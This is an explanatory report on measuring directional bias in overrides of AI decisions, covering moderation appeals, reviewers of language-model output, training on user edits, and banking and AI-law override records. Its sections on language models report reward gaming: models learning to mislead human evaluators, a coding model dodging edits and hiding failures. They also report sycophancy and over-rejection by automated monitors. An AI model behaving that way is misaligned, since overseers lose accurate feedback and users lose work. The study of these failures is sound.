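In most of its cases, the Centre never saw the content. If a platform doesn't send the material within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. It made 7,378 such rulings in the year, compared with 2,907 on the merits.

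| Appeals Centre Europe rulings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Merits: against the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Merits: for the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default: against the platform | 7,378 | 72% |

Platforms lost 59% of the rulings on the merits, and 88% when default rulings are included. Most of the reversals on the merits were restrictive, but roughly 73% of all rulings against platforms were permissive because of the default rulings. About 1,100 of those required a platform to take a post down, about 1,200 required it to restore one, and most of the other 5,000 or so concerned suspended accounts.

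Default rulings are less common for posts that are still online, because the Centre's staff can often follow a link to view the post. Once a platform has removed a post, only the platform can supply it. About two thirds of the rulings on removed posts were defaults, compared with about a third of those on posts left up. For account suspensions, platforms sent the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 cases, and the Centre overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could review. Nobody knows whether the other suspensions were more or less justified. A platform might withhold content when its decision looks weak, or it might simply fail to find it.

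Other dispute bodies have the same problem. User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those where staff reviewed the substance. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), which User Rights staff co-wrote. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes in the second half of 2025, compared with 39.1% of internal complaints. It suggests that stronger cases reach the outside bodies or that platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Default rulings could also explain much of the gap.

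A ruling also affects what people see only if the platform acts on it. By Eder and colleagues' measure, TikTok ultimately handled content in line with User Rights' view in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Among the 1,000 or more cases from the three campaign groups, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful in which platforms had carried out the ruling. An auditor measuring the net change in what people see online should count the posts that platforms actually removed or restored.

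### What the appeal figures leave out

Appeal statistics often don't show whether software made the first decision. Facebook automated 81% of its removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. The share was 99% for spam but 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Facebook's complaint figures combine automated and human decisions. When the company restores a post it removed for bullying, it is probably correcting a person's decision, so the reversal is weak evidence of how people override AI.

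The EU's public database of moderation decisions ought to fill this gap, since platforms must disclose automation in each entry. But Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions there as fully automated, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automation. X (formerly Twitter) labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost instantly. Platforms now have to use a common template for their reports, with categories that match the database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this will make mismatches between the two easier to find.

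The figures don't show how much a human reviewer contributed to the appeal either. The median complaint to Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours to resolve, compared with 9.2 hours for reports of illegal content, which Facebook says people review by hand. Software may be resolving many of the complaints, or Meta may have a shorter queue for them. Meta also cut its moderation staff in the EU from about 7,700 to about 5,900 in 2026 as it moved work to AI, according to Shopifreaks (2026).

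A reversal may also reflect a change in the rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, which platforms can rewrite. In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech. Suppose it removed a post in December under an old rule and the author appealed in February. A reviewer who applied the new rule would restore the post, and the record would show a permissive override even though both decisions were correct when Meta made them. Bugs can also distort the figures. One in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A burst of reversals after such a bug wouldn't mean that reviewers had become more lenient.

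Sometimes the reviewer knows more than the system did. For example, a user can explain that a post was a joke or a quotation, if the appeal form allows it. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports a preliminary finding by the European Commission that Meta's form makes such explanations difficult, which Meta disputes. Forms that make explaining easier might lead to more reversals, even with the same reviewers and software.

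A reversal may be only a second opinion rather than the correction of an error. Moderators on the same team disagree at modest but worrying rates, according to *Venire* (2024), which presents a machine-learning tool that sends cases likely to divide them to a panel. In 2023, Meta's software flagged a news outlet's video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times. One human reviewer thought it broke the rules, another thought it didn't, and company experts then decided to leave it up.

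When only removals are reviewed, such disagreement is enough to make reversals lean permissive. Suppose moderators review 2,000 borderline posts, each of which any moderator would remove half of the time. They remove 1,000, and all 1,000 users appeal. A second group of moderators, no more lenient than the first, restores about 500 posts, so every reversal is permissive. If the second group also reviewed the 1,000 posts left up, it would remove about 500 of them, and the net shift would be about zero.

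### Moderators who see the AI's verdict first

*Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research finding that moderators tend to rely too much on algorithmic suggestions, so their judgments closely match the AI's. This is ordinary automation bias, which pulls moderators towards removing posts the AI flags and leaving up posts it doesn't. The finding concerns agreement, so it doesn't show whether the pull is equally strong in both directions. In the radiology experiments, that depended on the task and the reader's experience.

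If the AI misses far more violations than it wrongly removes, as Facebook's figures suggest, moderators who follow its decisions will leave too much up. The same habit would hurt users who appeal, because reviewers who trust the AI's original flag will uphold some wrongful removals. A platform could therefore leave up too much content overall while still rejecting too many appeals.

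## Reviewers of language-model output

Language models write emails, reports and code, and some act as agents that run commands on a computer. A person or another model may review the work before it takes effect. Radiologists could overturn both flags and clearances, but these reviewers usually approve, edit or reject a single piece of work. Directional bias here means rejecting too much or too little, and measuring it requires knowing how reviewers treat both correct and incorrect outputs.

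### Strict reviewers and skilled reviewers

Suppose two people review the same outputs, half of which are wrong. The stricter reviewer rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 40% of the right ones. The other rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Both decide correctly 75% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures a reviewer's skill and threshold separately. It assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects every output above the threshold. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for correct and wrong outputs, then skill, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The lean, c, is how far the threshold lies above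 the midpoint between the peaks.

An auditor can calculate both from H, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and FA (for "false alarms"), the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 90% lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and, by symmetry, z(0.1) is −1.28.

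The formulas follow from the picture if the peak for right outputs is at 0, the peak for wrong outputs is at d′ and the threshold is at t. The share of right outputs above the threshold is FA, so t = −z(FA). The share of wrong outputs above it is H, so d′ − t = z(H). Adding the two equations gives d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and c = t − d′/2.

| Reviewer | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
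| Strict | 90% | 40% | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Lenient | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | +0.51 |

The two reviewers are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds. Comparing bail judges with a tool at the same release rate served the same purpose.

The value of c describes the reviewer, while the excess shift also depends on how many outputs are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the lenient reviewer rejects 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, which is 50 rejections too many. If 500 are wrong, the same reviewer rejects 350, which is 150 too few.

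A c of zero isn't necessarily the best threshold either. If one output in ten is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Douer and Meyer's rule is to reject an output only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. With these bell curves, the best c is ln(9)/d′, or about 1.4, so even the lenient reviewer rejects too readily. But at that threshold the reviewer would catch only a quarter of the wrong outputs. An organisation that finds this unacceptable must think a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

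The formulas assume that the bell curves have equal spread. If they don't, a reviewer who only moves the threshold will seem to have changed in skill too. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count before calculating the rates.

### What people miss when they check an AI's suggestions

Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas tables required half of the participants to type in corrections. It also randomised whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those had incorrect suggestions.

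People who had to type their corrections changed fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, as they would if they had a higher threshold for correcting. In a simple comparison, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type, and a regression found no difference. In the abstract of the published version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) report only that people who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions, which makes the typing requirement look more harmful than it was. They suggest removing the effect by having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

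The first three suggestions and the bonus made no clear difference, but attitudes to AI did. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, sceptics rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detected errors more reliably. But some of their advantage may come from the unusual mix of suggestions, since a participant would have scored 57% by rejecting all seven and only 43% by accepting them all. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same strictness could make sceptics less accurate than everyone else.

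People caught 82% of errors such as a confused digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Lack of knowledge also led them to reject right answers. Just 21% accepted the correct figure for BlackBerry, which depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Making reviewers stricter or more lenient would not fix both problems.

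The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how far the AI moved people from their own answers. A simulated hiring task did include unaided choices. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias on their own but followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90% of the time. The strong bias in their final decisions therefore came from the AI.

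### Approval rates for coding and writing assistants

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users are therefore willing to reject some of its work, but rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for changes, since a plan is easier to improve than a single command.

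Neither figure is evidence of directional bias, because most commands are probably safe and nobody knows how many plans deserved rejection. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. To test this, it had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

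These testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic published only H, the share of dangerous commands they rejected. Without the rate at which they rejected harmless commands in this test, we can't tell whether their d′ fell during the session. Suppose that early in the session they rejected 3% of harmless commands, the overall rejection rate among ordinary users. Their d′ would then be about 0.9. If they still rejected 3% of harmless commands late in the session, d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, meaning they had become worse at recognising danger. If they rejected only 0.5%, d′ would be unchanged, and they would only have raised their threshold for rejecting a command.

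A count of rejections could even make these users look too cautious. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and danger is the only good reason to reject one. Users who reject 300 commands, including only one of the dangerous ones, have rejected 290 more than the 10 they should have, but they have also let nine dangerous commands run. When some mistakes are much worse than others, an auditor needs to look at the dangerous cases separately.

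The 97% also leaves out commands that users never had to approve. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The Decoder reports that an earlier study by the company found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. People who would approve nearly anything may therefore be missing from much of the record.

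A log that ends when a programmer accepts an assistant's code suggestion would count the code as upheld even if the programmer later deleted it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and that programmers accepted some code only to delete it later. It now also measures how many accepted characters remain.

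Edits to prose are harder to classify because an auditor has to choose a scale, such as length, politeness or certainty, before assigning an edit a direction. An editor who often changes "will" to "may" makes a model's drafts more cautious, but the edits are warranted only if the drafts were too confident. An auditor can't tell from the edit rate alone which direction the edits went or whether they were warranted.

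### Models that review other models

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automated check. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, far more than the human testers did, but the published results don't include how many harmless commands it would have blocked. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked command. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow people down, but the figure could be the same if most of those blocks were mistakes.

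In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake by having five language models review restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each of the 19 tasks listed several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and included excerpts from customer reviews. The assistant recommended either a restaurant that met every requirement or one that failed exactly one. When the restaurant failed a requirement, the excerpts shown always included one that revealed the failure.

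The researchers varied the trace, a written account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. It ranged from nothing to a walkthrough of every requirement with an added claim to have double-checked one of them. They also varied whether each excerpt carried a label showing which restaurant it described. With three runs per combination, this gave 4,551 usable judgments. These are the results without labels:

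| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, plus double-checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

More detailed traces made the models reject more recommendations. The models already rejected nearly every wrong recommendation, so almost all of the extra rejections were of correct ones. The effect varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations without a trace and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rate rose from 22% to 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7.

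Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall in accuracy to the threshold. The combined figures support this, but those for Qwen are less clear. By those figures, its d′ fell from about 2.2 to about 0.7, and it rejected every wrong recommendation but also 96% of right ones, so it was barely telling them apart. The errors were too easy to catch for the test to show whether Qwen's skill also fell. Once a model catches every error, a stricter threshold can only add false alarms, which lowers the measured d′ even if the model's skill hasn't changed.

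Labelling the excerpts reduced false alarms from about 52% of correct recommendations to 30%, averaged over all traces. For about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the model's explanation was that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. Those rejections were arguably reasonable, since the models had instructions to verify claims against the evidence. With labels, that explanation disappeared, but false alarms still rose with the detail of the trace in three of the five models. For about half of the remaining false alarms, the explanation was that no excerpt confirmed some requirement, which the models had treated as evidence that the restaurant didn't meet it.

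Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a detailed trace prevents about 7 missed errors and adds about 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only a tenth are wrong, a missed error must do about 135 times as much harm.

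An organisation that relies on an automated reviewer should therefore test it on work known to be right as well as on planted errors. It should repeat the test whenever the format of the work changes, because a longer trace can raise the rejection rate even if the work is no worse. The reviewer's self-reported confidence may not help identify wrong rejections. Qwen's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. The corresponding averages for Google's Gemma 3 were 75.6 and 91.3, so a person could usefully check its low-confidence rejections.

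Adjusting a model's threshold without affecting its skill is also difficult. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, alters both skill and threshold, partly because the model generates a different answer to judge.

Chen and colleagues' study had no human participants, so it isn't evidence about human reviewers. A long account of careful checking might make a person more suspicious or more trusting.

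Scientific peer review offers related evidence about AI reviewers, though there they assess human work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from human and AI reviewers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, and they repeatedly exaggerated minor issues. But their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported, and one AI, GPT-5.2, scored higher overall than the best-rated humans. The AI reviewers were asked to list criticisms, so the study can't show how often they would have passed a sound paper.

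### When overrides become training data

Developers can use reviewers' decisions to train the next version of a model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two methods, which train the model either to reproduce the edited text or to prefer it to the model's own draft. If reviewers correct only one kind of error, either method will push the model away from that error and possibly towards the opposite one.

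Suppose a language model answers 1,000 refund requests, half of which deserve a refund. It wrongly refuses 50 and wrongly grants 50. Customers complain about refusals, so reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals but only 10% of the wrong refunds. The company trains a new model on these corrections, and it becomes more generous:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals / wrong refunds before review | 50 / 50 | 10 / 150 |
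| Wrong refusals / wrong refunds corrected | 40 / 5 | 8 / 15 |
| Total overrides | 45 | 23 |
| Errors left after review | 55 | 137 |
| Net shift towards refunds | +3.5% | −0.7% |
| Excess shift towards refunds | +3.5% | +13.3% |

Overrides fall by half and look almost balanced, but the number of errors left after review more than doubles. A drop in disagreement could also mislead someone auditing radiologists, but here the model has changed and the reviewers behave exactly as they did before.

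Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this outcome in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with rewards based on human preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks, although the models had not improved at either. Reviewers would override fewer wrong answers from models like these. However, this would be because the models had become more convincing, not because people had corrected only one kind of error.

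Cursor caught a similar problem in its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. Composer could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. An override log would have contained fewer bad edits to reject, but users would also have got less done.

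Cursor had been discarding cases in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because those cases never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting those cases as failures.

Approval can push a model in a harmful direction too. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. Users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it, so a low rate of complaints would not have shown that it was safe.

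Upheld outputs carry a similar risk if a developer trains a new model on them as correct answers. A reviewer may have left an output alone without reading it, and the new model will then learn to repeat any mistakes in it. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examined a related case, classifiers trained partly on labels from their own earlier versions. Accuracy improved with the extra data, but bias also increased.

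Giving more weight to underrepresented cases can reduce these distortions, but only if the developer knows why some cases drew a response. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) shows that many combinations of quality and response rates can produce the same ratings. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good, and users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The developer would receive 9 positive ratings and 10 negative ones. A model that was wrong half the time would get about the same split if users rated good and bad answers equally often. In simulations, the study used rough assumptions about response rates to estimate the true quality to within 4 to 13 percentage points.

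Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias*, give an example of how adjustment can fail. Two kinds of output are equally common, and the ideal training change is 0 for one and 2 for the other, an average of 1. Users correct 10% of the first kind and 90% of the second, so the average change among corrected outputs is 1.8. A developer who can't distinguish the two kinds knows only the overall correction rate of 50%, and weighting every correction by that rate leaves the average at 1.8. If users never correct some kind of output, the developer can't learn what is wrong with it by weighting, so someone has to check a sample directly.

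## Override records that banking and AI law require

A company that trains a language model on users' edits can largely decide what to record about them, but an EU bank that uses its own model to set its capital requirements must document each override, record who was responsible and analyse how the borrowers later performed. The binding rules don't mention the direction of overrides, but they require banks to keep data from before and after each one, which shows its direction.

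### How a borrower gets a grade

Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital, and riskier loans require more of it. A bank can calculate the amount from standard risk weights or, with its supervisor's permission, from its own models, an option called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* (2023), a chapter of the international Basel Framework, requires at least seven grades for companies and other large borrowers that haven't defaulted, and one for those that have. Each grade has a probability of default, which is the long-run average share of its borrowers who default within a year.

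Models for grading companies typically combine figures from the companies' accounts with a credit officer's answers to set questions, such as how good the management is. Most are statistical scorecards rather than modern AI, but the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, now also covers machine learning in its guide to internal models.

In that guide, the ECB (2026) defines an override as a discretionary change to an input, an intermediate result or the final grade. For example, if a model puts a manufacturer in a grade with a 2% probability of default, a credit officer who knows that the firm has just lost its biggest customer could move it to a grade with 4%. Answering the questions built into the model doesn't count as an override, so an officer who answers them too generously can improve a grade without the change appearing in the override log. Where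 ratings depend mainly on judgment, the ECB expects banks to have different analysts independently re-rate a sample of borrowers.

Upgrades lower the estimated risk, which reduces the capital the bank needs and can make a loan easier to approve. Lending staff therefore have a reason to want them. The Basel rules require someone who doesn't stand to benefit from the loan to make or approve the rating.

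### What banks have to record

The EU has turned the Basel Framework, an agreement among regulators, into law. Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation contains the main duties on overrides. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has published a bank's question quoting this article, along with its answer. A further regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) sets out what supervisors must check. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* and the ECB's guide give more detail.

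| Rules | What banks have to do about overrides | Different treatment of upgrades and downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Framework | Identify overrides, name the staff who approve them and track their performance separately | No |
| Article 172(3) | Document each override and who was responsible, and analyse how the borrowers later performed, including person by person | No |
| 2022 regulation | Set the permitted grounds and maximum extent in advance, and keep data from before and after each override | No |
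| EBA guidelines | Record the size, reason and date, and who made and approved the change; set a maximum override rate for each model | Yes: only overrides that lower the estimated risk need a limit on their size |
| ECB guide | Keep interim ratings, set thresholds for the override analysis and look for recurring causes | Yes: banks should restrict upgrades more than downgrades |

The recording duties are law, but the different treatment of upgrades comes from guidance. *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) notes that the ECB itself describes its supervisory expectations as non-binding. Still, a bank can't enforce a limit on upgrades without recording which overrides are upgrades.

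Regulators treat the two directions differently because a bank that underestimates risk may hold too little capital to survive its losses. If it overestimates risk, it ties up capital it could have lent, and borrowers may pay more. Like a retailer's preference for overstocking, this preference for caution can lead people to add the same margin twice. Banks already add a "margin of conservatism" to their estimates to cover uncertainty, so an officer who downgrades a borrower just to be safe adds a second margin.

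The ECB's guide allows overrides only to account for relevant information about a borrower's creditworthiness that the model doesn't capture well, so general caution isn't a sufficient reason. However, under the guide, a bank that lacks information about a material climate risk should consider a more conservative override.

A limit on upgrades can also make the record look more cautious than the officers are. Suppose they want to move 50 borrowers up two grades and 50 down two, but the bank allows upgrades of only one grade. The log will contain equal numbers of upgrades and downgrades, but the downgrades will total 100 grades and the upgrades 50. An auditor should check the bank's policy before attributing the difference to its staff.

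### Testing overrides against defaults

If a lender makes a loan, it eventually finds out whether the borrower defaulted, whichever way the override went. In its question to the EBA, the bank said that overrides have introduced a distortion if borrowers default less often than their original grades predicted but more often than their new grades predict.

For example, suppose officers move 1,000 borrowers from a grade with a 4% probability of default to one with 2%, and 30 of them (3%) default within a year. The net shift in estimated risk is −2 percentage points, the warranted shift is −1 and the excess shift is −1. The officers were right to upgrade these borrowers as a group, but they lowered the estimated risk by twice as much as the default rate warranted.

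A recession could produce the same result even if the upgrades were sound, because the probabilities are long-run averages and defaults rise in bad years. The auditor should therefore also compare the upgraded borrowers' default rate with that of borrowers whose grades nobody changed, over the same year.

The ECB wants banks to assess whether overrides improve a model's "discriminatory power", meaning how well it separates borrowers who default from those who don't. As with the probation scores, a ranking test measures skill and can miss directional bias. The EBA guidelines address this by having banks compare how accurately the model estimates risk before and after overrides.

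Each officer's overrides are hard to analyze because defaults are rare. An officer who moves 50 borrowers into the 2% grade should expect one default in a year. If their true risk is still 4%, the expected number is two, but there is about a 40% chance of one or none. A bank would need several years of records to tell whether an officer judges borrowers well or too generously, unless the officer made many overrides.

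Banks can also accidentally hide directional bias in overrides when they update their models. In its answer, the EBA says that banks should generally calculate each grade's probability of default from the grades borrowers had after overrides. Otherwise the estimates would ignore information that officers had and the model lacked. Suppose a grade contains 9,000 borrowers placed there by the model, of whom 2% default, and 1,000 whom officers upgraded, of whom 3% default. The new probability of default is 2.1%, which is correct for the grade as a whole but too low for the upgraded borrowers and slightly too high for the rest. Comparing the grade's default rate with its estimate would not reveal this error, which is a good reason to track overridden borrowers separately, as the Basel rules require.

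The rules also allow for cases where officers are right to override the model. The ECB treats many overrides as a possible sign of a weak model, and if one reason keeps recurring, the bank should consider adding it to the model. But if overrides don't consistently improve accuracy, the bank should tighten its override policy. The EBA encourages banks to give staff a fixed list of reasons, which makes recurring causes easier to count. But as the medication alerts show, people may pick whatever option gets them past the screen.

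Few public figures show how often bank staff raise or lower ratings, or whether the changes improve prediction. The supervisor's standard data may not show the direction either. Under the ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), banks report how many customers have an override, but not how many of those overrides raised or lowered the rating, so a bank with 200 upgrades would report the same number as one with 200 downgrades. Each bank records the direction in its own files, which outsiders can't see.

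### High-side and low-side overrides in US consumer lending

Lenders often compare a credit card or personal loan applicant's credit score with a cut-off. In the United States, a high-side override means refusing an applicant who passed, and a low-side override means approving one who failed. The names refer to the applicant's side of the cut-off, so high-side overrides are the strict ones. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, also covers overrides in which staff change the interest rate or fees.

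US law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Even if a credit score is fair, staff can treat applicants unequally when they override it. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2007) instructed examiners to ask savings institutions for the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type and any guidance staff had received on overriding. That agency closed in 2011, but other federal regulators also examine how lenders use credit scores. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) include a part on unequal treatment in applying these scores.

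Looking at only one kind of override can miss discrimination. In this invented example, two groups have the same scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who passed | 700 | 700 |
| Refused anyway (high-side) | 35 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Applicants who failed | 300 | 300 |
| Approved anyway (low-side) | 60 (20%) | 15 (5%) |
| Final approvals | 725 | 680 |

Staff refuse qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate, but they are four times as likely to make an exception for someone in group A as for someone in the other group. An examiner who checked only the refusals of qualified applicants would find no difference between the groups. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the racial difference was instead in the harsh overrides, and the lenient ones hid it.

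A gap like this doesn't prove discrimination, because more of the applicants in group A might have had large savings that the score ignored. Examiners also need to know why staff made each exception and whether they applied the same reasons to everyone.

The handbook also told examiners to ask for every cut-off the lender had used and the reasons for any change. Moving the cut-off changes which decisions count as overrides. If a lender lowers it from 660 to 640, approving someone with a score of 650 no longer counts as a low-side override.

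These counts don't show whether the overrides were good lending decisions. The lender can check low-side overrides by comparing how those borrowers repay with how borrowers just above the cut-off repay. It has no repayment records for high-side overrides because it never made the loans. Credit bureau records may show how some refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those loans could have had different terms. As with bail, outcomes are missing for the people the reviewer treated more strictly than the system recommended.

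### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act does not specifically require anyone to record the direction of overrides or test it for bias. Its main duties on logs and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy but not AI that grades companies. A bank's model for personal loans could therefore fall under both the AI Act and the banking rules.

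Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit, employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030.

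Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

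Such a log might contain no overrides. Suppose a credit-scoring system recommends approval and logs the recommendation, but the loan officer refuses the application in a different program. The system's log is complete, yet it doesn't include the officer's decision. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Even there, the log must identify the people who verified a match but need not record whether they rejected it.

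The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. A bank's probability of default covers a year, so a bank that kept its logs for only six months could delete them before it knew which decisions were right. Banking law may require longer storage, but a company that uses AI to screen job applicants might have no similar duty.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. The article does not mention the risk of rejecting correct outputs too often, or address reviewers who accept one kind of output and distrust the other.

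Some of the Act's broader duties could still lead organisations to study overrides. Providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale, and deployers must assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the system operates. An organisation might decide that doing this properly requires comparing overrides in each direction with what later turned out to be right, but the Act leaves that choice to the organisation. The EU's banking rules, by contrast, explicitly require analysis of overrides, and the Digital Services Act at least requires large platforms to report how many decisions they reverse after complaints.

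## How to audit an override log, step by step

An organisation can look for directional bias the same way whether or not a regulator asks it to. In a hypothetical year, an AI judges 10,000 cases, flagging 1,000 and clearing 9,000. Reviewers see every case and overturn 300 of the flags and 180 of the clearances.

### Definitions first, then the log

Before anyone opens the log, the organisation should write down which direction is "up", what counts as an override and how large a directional bias would matter. Otherwise, an auditor could see the results first and choose the definitions that support a preferred conclusion. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, judges overrode either 12% or 40% of release recommendations, depending on whether money bail counted as release.

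The ICO's *Human review*, an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a written test plan that states the sampling method, the sample size and the acceptable tolerances. In the example, "up" means towards flagging, and the organisation will tolerate an excess shift of 50 cases in either direction. An organisation that fears misses more than false alarms could aim for a surplus of flags instead, but it should write down how large.

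The log needs these fields for every case, including those where the reviewer upheld the output:

| Field | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| Output, score and the threshold in force | Direction of any override, and how close the case was to the line |
| Model version | Separates changes in the model from changes in the reviewers |
| Reviewer (as a code) and how the case reached them | Fair comparison between reviewers |
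| When the reviewer saw the output, if at all | A person who never saw an output can't have overridden it |
| Decision, with any replacement value | Direction and size of the change |
| Times of opening and deciding | Very fast decisions suggest that nobody read the case |
| Later outcome, with its date and source | A check on the decision that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion |

As with the medication alerts described earlier, a field for reasons is less useful than it sounds. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed 4.2 million overridden alerts from two Saudi hospitals. In 38% of them the doctor picked "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43% "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the doctor overrode the alert.

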